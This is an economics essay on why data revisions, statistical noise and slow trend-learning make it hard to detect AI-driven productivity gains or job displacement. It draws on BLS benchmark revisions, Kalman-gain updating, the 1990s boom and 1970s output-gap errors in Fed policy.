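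AI may have had nothing to do with this. California Insider's *US Job Growth Weaker Than First Reported* quotes two preliminary reasons from the BLS: employers had reported fewer workers to the tax authorities than to the survey, and firms that did not answer the survey had fewer workers than those that did. The bureau could not yet say how much the birth-death model had contributed. If ordinary errors can hide the loss of half a year's job growth, they could also hide a good deal of displacement by AI.

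The net revision for March 2026 was small, but it conceals errors in individual industries that are much larger in total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists these in *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026). The survey had counted 87,000 too few jobs in information, or 3 percent of that sector, and 85,000 too few in financial activities, which includes insurance, but 76,000 too many in professional and business services. Regardless of sign, the errors in the eleven major sectors add up to 745,000 jobs, more than nine times the net figure. The net revision was also hard to predict. Berger (2026), in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, judged the day before that an upward revision was more likely than a downward one.

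Those three sectors do a lot of office work, so they are a natural place to look for AI displacement. The monthly figures overstated job losses or understated job gains in information and finance, and did the reverse in professional and business services.

The benchmark also makes job losses harder to date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics spreads the error evenly over the year before March, assuming that it built up at a steady rate. Suppose insurers cut 60,000 jobs in January 2026 and the survey missed all of them. The revised series would show 5,000 extra losses a month from April 2025 onward, so the decline would appear to begin nine months too early. A researcher trying to link the cuts to the release of a particular AI model would do better to use the tax records, which include a headcount for each month.

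The tax records also show the survey's errors sooner. If the survey misses a job lost in April 2026, the BLS won't correct the official monthly series until it finalizes the March 2027 benchmark in February 2028. An analyst who checks the tax records every quarter can find the error around the end of 2026, more than a year earlier.

### Why productivity is harder to measure than its parts

Errors in the job count also affect productivity figures, because the BLS uses the payroll survey to estimate hours worked. If a benchmark revision lowers employment by half a percent over a year, it lowers hours by roughly as much. Productivity growth for that year then rises by about half a percentage point if the output figure stays the same.

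Productivity growth is a residual, meaning what remains after subtracting one measured quantity from another:

productivity growth ≈ output growth − hours growth

Productivity growth is output growth minus growth in hours worked. Jacobs and van Norden (2016), in *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, give two reasons why this makes it less reliable than output or employment growth. First, firms usually employ more labor when they produce more, so much of the real movement in output and hours cancels out, and productivity varies less than output does. Second, revisions to output and hours are much less closely related than output and hours themselves, so the errors cancel less and end up just as large as those in the other series.

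In *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, four BLS economists (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) compared the first published figure for each of the 64 quarters from 2000 to 2015 with the figure published five years later. All the growth rates are annualized, meaning they show how much the quantity would grow in a year at that quarter's pace.

The size of the productivity revisions follows from the revisions to output and hours. If σ is the standard deviation of each set of revisions and ρ is the correlation between them, then:

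σ²(productivity) = σ²(output) + σ²(hours) − 2ρ × σ(output) × σ(hours)

Glaser and colleagues found that revisions had a standard deviation of 2.13 percentage points for output and 0.90 for hours, with a correlation of 0.17 between them. The formula for the standard deviation of a difference gives √(4.54 + 0.81 − 0.65), or 2.17 points, which matches the figure they measured for productivity. If the two sets of revisions had been perfectly correlated, the standard deviation for productivity would have been 1.23 points.

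Output growth and hours growth are much more closely related. The standard deviations of the five-year figures imply a correlation of about 0.6. To compare the errors with the real movements, Glaser and colleagues divided the average squared revision by the variance of the five-year figures. This ratio was 0.09 for hours, 0.40 for output and 0.56 for productivity, so the first figures for hours are far more reliable than the first figures for productivity.

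### How long the figures take to settle

The first figure for a quarter's productivity growth differed from the figure published five years later by an average of 1.64 percentage points, up or down. The first figures averaged 2.18 percent, so the average revision was about three-quarters as large as average growth. If AI added one percentage point to productivity growth, the effect in any one quarter would be smaller than the average revision.

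Estimates of hours worked settle after about two years, by which time the BLS has twice revised most months' job counts to match tax records. Estimates of output take about five years to settle. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) starts with incomplete data and projections, replaces them as tax and survey data arrive, and revises several years of past estimates each year.

Every five years the BEA also makes a comprehensive revision, which can change what counts as output. In 2013 it began to treat research and development and original artistic works as investment. This raised the measured size of the economy in 2011 by 3.1 percent but raised average annual output growth since 1995 by only 0.17 percentage points. Growth in individual quarters changed much more, with revisions ranging from −2.4 to +2.5 percentage points.

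Glaser and colleagues found no relationship between the direction in which agencies revised a quarter's figures in the first few months and the direction of later revisions. Revisions were largest for the first quarter of the year, and recessions made them larger. For each first quarter from 2009 to 2012, the BEA cut its figure for output growth by more than 1.5 percentage points about two years later. Anyone trying to judge during those years whether the economy had changed permanently was working with figures that would later change considerably.

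The BEA began using credit card transactions and other fast data during the pandemic, and Glaser and colleagues expect this to make revisions smaller. Averages over many quarters are also much more reliable than figures for single quarters, though economists have to wait longer for them. Across all 64 quarters, average growth was revised from 2.18 percent in the first figures to 1.86 percent five years later, a difference of only 0.32 points.

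### Revision and hindsight

Even if the first figures never needed revision, economists would need data from later years to tell whether a trend had changed. Suppose productivity grows by 2.5 percent in a year, after a decade of 1.5 percent annual growth, and the BLS measures this exactly. AI may have raised the trend, or the country may have had one good year. Economists will conclude that the trend had risen if growth stays at 2.5 percent for the next four years, and that the good year was a blip if growth falls back to 1.5 percent.

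In *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) separated this effect of hindsight from the effect of data revision. They collected 408 old editions of the official American figures for labor productivity, published from 1968 to 2023, and 32 for multifactor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined), published from 1995 to 2022. Each edition shows the whole series as it stood at the time. They then used the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate as new data arrive, to calculate how uncertain an economist should be about a given year's trend at each stage.

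The table gives the share of the original uncertainty that remains, where uncertainty means the variance of the error in the estimated trend.

| Available data | Labor productivity | Multifactor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier years only | 97% | 92% |
| Plus the first figure for the year in question | 81% | 87% |
| Plus all revisions to that figure | 67% | 78% |
| Plus figures for the next eleven years | 26% | 36% |

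(The top row is below 100 percent because it leaves out uncertainty about the model's own settings.) For labor productivity, revisions to a year's figure remove 14 points of uncertainty, and growth figures for later years remove 41. For multifactor productivity, the revisions remove 9 points and the later years 42. The comparison is uneven, since it sets eleven years of new data against corrections to a single year. But an economist who wants to recognize a new trend quickly can't have the later years' figures in advance, however good the statistics are. Goto and colleagues therefore see diminishing returns to making the data faster and more accurate. Earlier research on the output gap also found that data from later years mattered more than revisions.

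Productivity estimates can change a lot in hindsight. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) first put 2010 growth in multifactor productivity at potential output, a measure that excludes the effects of the business cycle, at 1.2 percent. CBO later lowered this figure to 0.6 percent, then raised it to about 3.0 percent in March 2021.

The official figure for actual multifactor productivity growth in 2010 stayed close to 3.0 percent, but the CBO changed its view of how much of that growth was a temporary rebound from the recession. It first considered more than half of the growth temporary, but eleven years later it considered almost none of it temporary. Many economists now face the same question about AI, because a year of strong productivity growth may reflect a lasting change or a passing boom in spending.

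Data revision and ordinary hindsight do not fully explain a change of this kind. Goto and colleagues acknowledge that their model, in which estimates of the trend change little after five years, offers little insight into reversals a decade later. Their percentages also depend on the model's assumption that the trend drifts from year to year. If AI changed the trend in one large jump, economists might recognize it sooner.

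### The third quarter of 2026

In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that productivity had grown at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter. On December 8 it raised the estimate to 4.9 percent, the highest rate since the third quarter of 2020. *Productivity and Costs* (BLS, 2026) attributes almost all of the change to output. Output growth was revised up by 1.2 points, and hours growth was revised down by 0.1 points.

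In November, the available figures showed quarterly productivity growth of 3.6 percent. This was well above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947, but within the normal range because quarterly figures vary widely. Growth over the past year was more informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate of 2.1 percent, slightly below the long-run average. The sensible conclusion was that AI had not yet made a visible difference to national productivity.

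A month later, the same person would have had more reason to believe in an AI boom. Productivity in the quarter had grown at more than twice its long-run rate, with output up 4.9 percent and hours flat. Productivity growth over the year was now 2.4 percent, slightly above the long-run average instead of slightly below. Mutikani (2026) suggests that the surge could explain why employers were adding so few jobs while the economy grew strongly.

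The revision is weaker evidence of displacement than it seems. The BLS had already estimated in November that hours had barely grown, and in December it changed that estimate by only a tenth of a point. The main change was a higher estimate of output. When hours are flat, revising output up also raises measured productivity, but it does not explain why hours are flat. The shrinking labor force is still a good explanation for that. In manufacturing, the agencies revised output down, and a productivity gain of 0.3 percent became a loss of 0.5 percent.

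The longer averages support the view that something has changed. Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. But much of the recent period came before businesses used AI widely, and the BEA can still revise its output estimates for the last few years.

The 4.9 percent figure is not final either. Another revision of the size Glaser and colleagues found typical would change the third quarter's growth to about 3.3 or 6.5 percent. If revisions follow the pattern of 2000 to 2015, the estimate of hours will settle in late 2028 and the estimate of output in late 2031.

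## How long a new productivity trend takes to recognize

Even if later revisions left the estimate of 4.9 percent productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 unchanged, economists would still have to decide how much of that growth will last. Productivity swings from year to year for temporary reasons. In a recession, for example, firms keep underused staff on the payroll, so output per hour drops, then recovers when orders return. Most swings don't mark a new trend, but economists who ignore them all will miss a real change when it comes.

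### A rule for learning from surprises

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) reduced the problem to two equations in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*. The first splits each year's productivity growth into a trend and noise. The second lets the trend drift a little each year.

growth = trend + noise

trend = last year's trend + shift

Nobody can observe the trend, so the economist estimates it and corrects the estimate every year. The surprise is the latest growth figure minus the old estimate.

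new estimate = old estimate + gain × surprise

The Kalman gain is the share of each surprise that the economist counts as a change in trend. The estimate would simply equal last year's growth if the gain were 1, and would never change if it were 0.

The best gain depends on how much the trend usually shifts in a year compared with the size of the noise. If φ is the variance of the shifts divided by the variance of the noise, then:

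gain = (φ / 2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1)

Edge and colleagues mostly use a yearly gain of 0.115, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.015. At that ratio, the noise in a typical year is about eight times as large as the shift in trend. Most of any surprise is therefore probably noise, so the economist should ignore almost nine-tenths of it.

Suppose the trend jumps from 1.5 to 3 percent and, for simplicity, productivity then grows by exactly 3 percent every year. The first surprise is 1.5 points, so the estimate rises by 0.115 × 1.5, or 0.17 points, to 1.67 percent. The next surprise is smaller, so the estimate rises by less, to 1.83 percent. After three years it is 1.96 percent, which means the economist has recognized less than a third of the increase.

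Each year, 88.5 percent of the remaining error persists, so the unrecognized share after n years is 0.885ⁿ. That share falls to half after 5.7 years and to a tenth after about 19.

A higher gain would speed up recognition but also let in more noise. The last column of the table shows how far noise alone would typically push the estimate from an unchanging trend. This equals √(gain / (2 − gain)) times the standard deviation of the noise, which is 1.5 points here.

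| Yearly gain | Years to recognize half the jump | Estimate after three years | Typical false movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8.3 | 1.83% | 0.31 points |
| 0.115 | 5.7 | 1.96% | 0.37 points |
| 0.22 | 2.8 | 2.29% | 0.53 points |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.81% | 0.87 points |

An economist using a gain of 0.5 would recognize half of a real jump within a year, but would also regularly report shifts of almost a percentage point that had not happened.

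Nobody knows the right gain precisely. Edge and colleagues took theirs from James Stock and Mark Watson, whose work on GDP growth implies a gain of 0.03 per quarter, which compounds to 0.115 over a year. Another economist estimated 0.22. In one study, the 90 percent confidence interval included zero, and a gain of zero would mean that the trend never changes. These estimates also come from revised data. Initially published figures contain more error, so the best gain in real time is probably lower and recognition slower.

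### The 1970s, the 1990s and the 2000s

American productivity growth slowed in about 1973, from roughly 3 percent a year to 1.5 percent. The president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated the trend at 2.8 percent in early 1970, 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Its estimate had fallen about halfway to the new rate after four years and reached it after six, by which time inflation was high. Outside government, the economist George Perry was still very optimistic about the trend in 1977, and academic economists began to agree that growth had slowed only at the end of the decade.

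The updating rule's estimate of the trend, based on the figures that economists had at the time, fell by 1.2 points between 1970 and 1980, and the council's estimate fell by 1.3. The 1970s correction was quicker than the example of a jump would suggest, partly because the recession that began in late 1973 happened to pull productivity down just as the trend was falling. The rule's estimate dropped by 0.8 points between January 1974 and January 1975. If the slowdown had begun during a boom, economists would probably have taken longer to recognize it.

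The next turn was upward, and economists now usually place it in the mid-1990s. The table shows estimates of trend growth, in percent, made at the start of each year. The professional forecasters are private economists who take part in a regular survey.

| Year | Congressional Budget Office | Council of Economic Advisers | Professional forecasters | Updating rule (gain 0.115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
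| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The boom was under way by 1997, yet three of the four columns dip that year and the council's estimate is the same as in 1995. Economists had no reason to expect a boom from the published figures. In January 1997, those figures put productivity growth at 0.2 percent for 1995 and 0.7 percent for 1996. By January 2000, the agencies had revised them to 1.0 and 2.7 percent. Part of the leap in the 2000 estimates came from a change in how the government measured output, which raised measured growth for earlier years too.

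Accurate data would have removed the dip in the estimate, but the boom would still have been recognized late. When Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the data as it stood in 2004, the estimate rose only from 1.7 percent in 1995 to 1.9 percent in 2000. Even with nearly perfect information about the past, a cautious economist would have recognized little of the boom four years after it began.

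Growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, and forecasters again took several years to recognize it fully, according to Williams, who helped create the updating rule and is now president of the New York Fed. In a May 2026 speech, he compared the rule with the Council of Economic Advisers' estimates from the 1970s and with 35 years of answers from professional forecasters, and found that the rule still tracks them closely. Because the rule is more than 20 years old, he calls the later part of the comparison "a true out-of-sample test."

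The test is good, but it shows only that forecasters recognize a new trend about as slowly as the rule does. The rule uses past productivity figures alone, so someone with other useful evidence might recognize the trend sooner.

Williams gave AI as the reason the subject is timely but declined to speculate about its effects. His rule can still be applied to the current figures. Productivity grew by 2.7 percent a year over the three years to early 2026, according to the investment firm First Trust's *Is Productivity Growth Picking Up?* With a gain of 0.115, an economist who began that period with an estimate of 1.5 percent, the average of the 2010s, would have ended it with an estimate of about 1.9 percent. The alternative gains of 0.08 and 0.22 give 1.8 and 2.1 percent. Economists who still doubt the boom in late 2026 are therefore behaving normally, as were those who doubted the last one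 in 1998.

### Greenspan in 1996

In 1996, before the productivity figures showed an improvement, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan believed that productivity was rising and that the data were wrong. *Fed Study Bolsters Greenspan's Optimistic Outlook on Economy* (Wessel, 1996) quotes an October speech in which he listed decades of technological advances and asked, "why have our recent productivity data failed to register an improvement?"

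Greenspan's first clue was a rise in orders for high-tech equipment in 1993, which was odd in a sluggish economy. Orders and profits kept rising through 1994 and 1995, and he concluded that plant managers expected high returns from the new technology and were getting them. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth*, a study of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Fed's interest-rate committee, reproduces his later account.

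Profits also allow a more direct calculation. If labor is a firm's only cost, its price equals the wage bill for each unit plus a profit margin, so:

productivity growth ≈ wage growth − price growth + growth in the profit margin

If wages rise by 4 percent and prices by 2 percent, margins will shrink unless output per hour rises by about 2 percent. If margins are growing, productivity must be rising even faster. This inference is not certain, because cheaper imported parts would also let a firm pay more without raising its prices.

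Data on different kinds of business suggested where the missing productivity might be. Fed economists had separated corporations from unincorporated businesses such as partnerships, many of them in services. In a June 2000 speech (Federal Reserve Board, 2000), Greenspan said that the old data, taken at face value, implied that output per hour in unincorporated businesses was no higher in the late 1990s than in 1985, despite all the computers they had bought.

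Greenspan's views on productivity helped persuade the FOMC to hold interest rates steady in 1996 when others wanted to raise them, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom*. Later figures supported him. In September 1996, official data put average productivity growth from 1989 to 1995 at 0.89 percent a year. The FRED Blog (2026) reports that the estimate for those years had risen to 1.40 percent by February 2000 and is now 1.51 percent. Growth in 1996 also turned out to be strong. Greenspan recognized the new trend about three years before the Council of Economic Advisers did.

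It is harder to tell whether Greenspan's call reflected skill. Suppose a skilled judge gets nine such calls in ten right and an unskilled one gets five in ten. Someone who thought Greenspan equally likely to be either should, after one correct call, put the chance that he was skilled at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64 percent. A second correct call would raise it to 76 percent, but his record doesn't contain one. He became chairman in 1987, long after the slowdown of the 1970s, and left in January 2006, about a year after the next slowdown began. People also remember Greenspan because he was right, while Perry's mistaken optimism in 1977 is much less famous.

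In Greenspan's favor, he made the claim publicly before the revisions and gave reasons that others could check. But some of the revision had little to do with those reasons. The new way of measuring output added about 0.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth between 1987 and 1994. In June 2000 he was still waiting for data to show whether the puzzle about unincorporated businesses had disappeared.

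The American Prospect raises a different objection to the usual story. If official figures understated productivity growth, they also understated economic growth, so correcting the error would not by itself show that the economy had more room to grow. This objection is correct and weakens the link between Greenspan's insight and his interest-rate policy, but it does not affect his claim that productivity was growing faster than the data showed.

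Others can copy his method. Anderson and Kliesen (2012), in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*, found that policymakers in the 1990s formed their first impressions largely from anecdotes and later came to distrust the official data. In 2026, his method gives a mixed answer. Firms are investing heavily in AI, as they did in computers in the 1990s, but inflation is persistent, so rising wages and profits are weaker evidence of hidden productivity growth than they were in 1996.

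### Two speeds instead of a drifting trend

James Kahn and Robert Rich built a model that can recognize a new trend sooner. It assumes that productivity growth switches occasionally between only two trends, one slow and one fast, so economists only have to work out which one the economy is in. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) estimates the two trends at 1.3 and 3.0 percent.

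Suppose an economist thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the economy is in the fast state, and productivity then grows by 3 percent a year. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, growth of 3 percent is about 1.9 times as likely in the fast state as in the slow one, so the odds nearly double each year. Using productivity figures alone, the economist would not put the probability above one-half until the fifth year.

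Kahn and Rich shorten the wait by adding real wages and consumption per hour worked, which tend to grow at the same rate as productivity in the long run. If these series were as informative as productivity and their noise were unrelated, the probability would reach about 70 percent in the second year. But some of the noise is shared, so the extra series help less than that.

The Cleveland Fed tested the model on the data available at the time. It dates the acceleration to 1997. The model's probability of fast growth had clearly risen by 1998, and by 1999 it was almost the same as with full hindsight. After the slowdown of 2005, the probability fell clearly in 2006 and had nearly settled by 2007. Both delays are two years or less, much shorter than the forecasters' delays. The slowdown is the more convincing test, because Kahn and Rich designed the model after the 1990s boom but before anyone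 could be sure that the boom had ended.

The model has also given false alarms, mostly around major turning points such as the recession of 2007 to 2009. It is also sensitive to data revisions. The Cleveland Fed reported that the probability of fast growth was below 5 percent until late 2024, then jumped to 41 percent with new and revised data. The revisions had raised average productivity growth since 2019 by only 0.21 percentage points a year, though they raised wages and consumption by more. In *Is the Recent Pickup in Productivity Growth Sustainable?* (April 2025), the Cleveland Fed still called the latest readings ambiguous but considered it more likely that fast growth had returned in 2022.

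The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a similar model to estimate the probability of fast growth at the end of 2025. The estimate was 57 percent based on labor productivity but only 21 percent based on multifactor productivity. The estimates differ because firms have been giving workers more equipment and software, which raises output per hour even if the economy does not use labor and capital together any more efficiently.

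The San Francisco Fed also ran its model on data ending in 1997. Both probabilities were rising but neither was conclusive, and labor productivity gave the more optimistic reading, much as it does now. The similarity is encouraging for anyone who expects an AI boom, but a false alarm could look the same at this stage. Although the model results are still inconclusive, the Federal Reserve's policy statement in the summer of 2026 called productivity growth "strong". *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) notes this description, then asks whether productivity growth is accelerating at all.

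### Adding more indicators

*Tracking the Slowdown in Long-Run GDP Growth* (Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, 2016) used 28 data series to separate the trend in GDP growth from the business cycle. GDP growth is the sum of growth in productivity and growth in hours worked. Frequent indicators, such as business surveys, car sales and unemployment claims, show where the economy is in the cycle. The remaining movement in GDP growth is either brief noise or a change in the trend.

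Consumption helps distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones, because households tend to spend more of a rise in income when they expect it to last. The model therefore assumes that consumption and GDP have the same long-run growth rate.

The three economists reran the model for each day new data came out between January 2000 and June 2015, using only the figures available then. The estimate of long-run GDP growth fell from about 4 percent in early 2000 to about 2.5 percent just after the recession of 2007 to 2009. It dropped sharply in July 2010, when revisions cut consumption growth in the first year of the recovery from 2.5 to 1.6 percent. From then on, the model clearly attributed the slow recovery to a lower trend. Without consumption data, it would have taken another year to do so.

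Standard statistical tests did not detect a break in the trend until 2012 at the earliest. In mid-2015, professional forecasters still expected long-run growth of 2.5 percent, while the model's estimate was about 2 percent. But one of the tests dates the break to 2000, which would mean that even the model took ten years to detect it with confidence.

More data does not always help. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues' measure of uncertainty about the trend fell from 0.84 with only GDP and unemployment to 0.53 with their 28 series, but rose to 0.62 with 155. Goto and colleagues found that new trends appeared in early estimates a few years late, and that false ones sometimes appeared around recessions.

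AI could weaken the extra evidence that makes these models faster. Kahn and Rich's model relies on wages keeping pace with productivity, and both models rely on consumption. If AI let firms produce more with fewer people, the gains might go mostly to shareholders, and workers who feared for their jobs might save more. Wages and consumption would then lag behind productivity, and the models would take longer to detect the new trend. Workers' share of business output has already fallen from 65 percent in the early 1950s to a record low of 54.1 percent in early 2026, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab.

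### From productivity to jobs

Even a well-established rise in productivity growth would not show that AI was displacing workers. Suppose AI takes over the work of 3 percent of the workforce and total output stays the same. Output per hour rises by about 3 percent. Now suppose those workers all find new jobs that are as productive as the rest of the economy. Hours return to their old level and output rises by 3 percent, so output per hour is still about 3 percent higher than it was before AI took over the work. The productivity figures are the same whether the displaced workers stay unemployed or all find new jobs.

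In the 1990s, faster productivity growth came with plentiful jobs. Edge and colleagues' simulations suggest that slow recognition of the new trend contributed to this. If people realized at once that productivity growth had permanently risen, they would feel richer and work less, and higher interest rates would discourage investment. If they recognize it gradually, employment and investment boom instead. In Williams's newer simulations, hours dip slightly at first even with gradual recognition. A small fall in hours during a productivity boom could therefore come from people choosing to work less, even if no workers are displaced.

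Productivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains since late 2022. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but AI use explains little of the change in each industry's contribution to overall growth. Indeed's economists suggest that employers may be getting more out of their existing staff, which cannot go on indefinitely.

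Job losses could also be serious for the people affected but too small to see in the productivity trend. If AI eliminated all of the roughly 300,000 claims-handling jobs over three years, and total output stayed the same, productivity growth would be about 0.06 percentage points a year higher. The noise in a typical year is about 25 times as large.

Even a loss of five million jobs over five years would be hard to recognize from productivity data. That is about 3 percent of American employment, so if output were unaffected, productivity growth would be about 0.6 percentage points a year higher. After five years, an economist using a gain of 0.115 would have raised the trend estimate by just under 0.3 points, which is less than noise alone typically moves it. If those five million people kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would have risen by about three percentage points over the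 same five years.

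## The 1970s errors about the output gap

If AI put five million people out of work and unemployment rose by three percentage points, the Federal Reserve would have to decide within weeks how much of the rise was slack, before the productivity trend became clear. The Fed repeatedly faced this kind of decision in the 1970s, when official figures showed far more slack than later estimates do. Interest rates stayed low and inflation rose. Economists have since reconstructed the figures available at the time, so they can measure the mistake and trace its effects.

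### Rebuilding the figures of the time

*Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2002) describes how Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, reconstructed the output gap estimates that policymakers could have seen at the time. The Council of Economic Advisers had published an official estimate of potential output since 1962, and the Commerce Department's monthly magazine, *Business Conditions Digest*, printed the gap between that estimate and actual output. For each quarter from late 1968 to the end of 1976, Orphanides used the latest gap then available in the magazine. He found no such series for 1977 to 1979, so he combined the council's yearly estimates of potential output with the first published figures for actual output.

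He then compared these real-time gaps with the figures available in October 1999. The real-time data overstated slack by about 2 percentage points in 1969 and by more than 10 points in 1975, and the error then shrank. For the second quarter of 1975, the government first reported that output was about 15 percent below potential. It cut that figure to 10 percent in January 1977 and about 8 percent by 1979, and kept cutting it after that.

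The 1999 figures are also estimates, but they draw on 25 more years of data, and a 10-point difference is too large for the choice of method to explain.

### Why there seemed to be so much slack

Some of the error in the output gap came from the figures for actual output. By early 1975, the official data understated growth over the previous three years by about 3 percentage points. The errors in individual quarters were not unusually large for such data, but they added up to a large error in the level of output. Orphanides estimates that they explain as much as 5 points of the 1975 error in the gap. The estimate is rough because it depends on which earlier quarter he takes as the starting point.

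The rest came from potential output. The economy had grown by 4.2 percent a year from 1950 to 1969, and the council expected that to continue. In 1970 it raised its estimate of potential growth from 4 to 4.3 percent. But productivity growth was slowing, and economists recognized this only gradually. The council went back to 4 percent in 1974, cut its estimate by a quarter of a point in 1976 and by another quarter a year later, and was down to 3 percent by 1979. Errors in the growth rate also accumulate. If potential output grows by 3.3 percent a year and the council assumes 4.3, its estimate of potential output is 1 percent too high after a year and about 5 percent after five.

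The council also assumed that the natural rate of unemployment was 4 percent. Okun's law, a rule of thumb named after the economist Arthur Okun, links this to output:

output gap ≈ −c × (unemployment rate − natural rate)

Economists in the 1970s took c, the Okun coefficient, to be about 3, while economists now usually put it between 2 and 2.5. If the true natural rate was 6 percent, the council's assumption made potential output look about 6 percent too high. This error overlaps with the error about growth, so the two can't simply be added.

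The council's estimate of the natural rate of unemployment was too low from the beginning. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated the rate for early 1966 at 5.7 percent, according to *Minding the Gap* (Kozicki and Tinsley, 2005). The council raised its estimate to 4.9 percent in 1977 and 5.1 percent in 1979, correcting roughly half of the error after thirteen years. The budget office's later estimate for those two years is about 6 percent or higher.

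Outside researchers also missed the error. Peter Clark, whose work led to the 1977 revision, wrote in 1979 that researchers between 1964 and 1974 had disagreed about methods but hardly at all about results. Their estimates of potential output were similar to the council's or even higher. Inflation finally prompted a review when it accelerated in 1973, although output seemed to be well below potential. In January 1974 the council admitted that its estimates had become more uncertain and lowered them. Then the energy crisis and a deep recession made it very hard to tell a lower trend from a temporary slump, and the next revision came two years later.

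### From a wrong gap to a wrong interest rate

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the Fed controls. All the quantities are in percent:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The Taylor rule sets the interest rate, in percent, at 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × the output gap. The first 2 is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that keeps the economy in balance, and the second is the inflation target. With inflation at 6 percent and no output gap, the rule gives 2 + 6 + 2, or 10 percent. If the central bank wrongly believes that the gap is −10 percent, the rule gives 5 percent, which is below inflation. People could then borrow money and repay less than they borrowed, after adjusting for inflation.

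Because the rule gives the output gap a weight of one-half, errors of 2 to more than 10 points in the gap make the rule's interest rate 1 to more than 5 points too low. In the two years before inflation took off in 1974, the first published figures also understated inflation by more than 1 point, which lowers the rule's rate by another 1.5 points.

Taylor applied his rule to the 1970s using revised data. The Fed's actual interest rate was consistently lower than the rate the rule prescribed, and he concluded that the Fed would have avoided its inflationary policies if it had followed the rule. When Orphanides used real-time data instead, most of the difference disappeared. If the Fed had known and followed the rule at the time, it would have set much the same rates as it did.

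Nobody had yet proposed the formula, but the FOMC, the Fed's interest-rate committee, reasoned in a similar way, according to its records. In August 1970, when inflation was still above 4 percent, its members were evenly divided over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued that output was on course to be 5.5 to 6 percent below potential by mid-1971, which was "not satisfactory as a goal of policy." The committee eased policy. In May 1975 the staff told the committee that there was "such a large amount of slack in the economy" that faster growth would hardly affect inflation.

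The committee did not always act on such advice. It declined to ease further in 1975, and inflation still turned out worse than the staff expected. In 1976 it kept its rate about 2 points above what the rule gives with the published gap, which is the rate the rule would give if the gap were 4 points smaller. In January 1977 the council cut its estimate of potential output by the same 4 points, so some officials may have seen the revision coming.

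Officials from both the Fed and the White House later admitted the mistake. Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman for most of the decade, blamed the inflation partly on delay in recognizing that productivity growth had slowed and the natural rate of unemployment had risen. Herbert Stein, who had chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Nixon, said the council's "most serious error" was believing that the natural rate was 4 percent.

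### From a wrong interest rate to lasting inflation

Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, worked out how much inflation a persistent error about the gap would produce. Suppose a central bank sets its interest rate i according to inflation π and the output gap y:

i = α + βπ + γy

Here β is how much the bank raises its rate for each point of inflation, γ is how much it raises it for each point of the output gap, and α is a constant. Let r* be the interest rate after inflation that keeps the economy in balance, and π* the inflation target. When the economy has settled at the target and the gap is zero:

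r* + π* = α + βπ*

Now suppose that the gap is still zero but the bank always believes that it is −x. Inflation settles at some other rate, π′:

r* + π′ = α + βπ′ − γx

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives:

π′ − π* = β(π′ − π*) − γx

Collecting the inflation terms on one side gives the result:

extra inflation = π′ − π* = γx / (β − 1)

The bank sets its interest rate γx too low because it sees slack that doesn't exist. The low rate pushes inflation up, and the bank raises its rate by β points for each extra point of inflation. The real interest rate, which is the bank's rate minus inflation, therefore rises by β − 1 for each of those points. Inflation stops rising when the increases in the real rate add up to γx.

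In the Taylor rule, β is 1.5 and γ is 0.5, so each point of imagined slack adds one point of inflation. A central bank aiming for 2 percent inflation would end up with 8 percent if it persistently overestimated slack by 6 points.

Orphanides used Fed staff forecasts to estimate how the Fed actually set interest rates. For 1966 to mid-1979, he found that β was about 1.64 and γ/(β − 1) was about 0.9, so each point of overstated slack added about 0.9 points of inflation. Real-time figures overstated slack by an average of 4.9 points in that period, which implies about 4.4 points of extra inflation. If the Fed was aiming for 2 percent inflation, its policy would therefore have led to more than 6 percent.

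After 1979, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, the Fed responded less than half as strongly to the gap. Real-time figures still overstated slack by an average of 3.6 points, but this error added only about 1.2 points of inflation. If the Fed had responded this weakly from the start, the larger errors of the 1970s would have added about 1.7 points of inflation instead of 4.4. The Fed could therefore have avoided most of the added inflation without estimating the gap any better.

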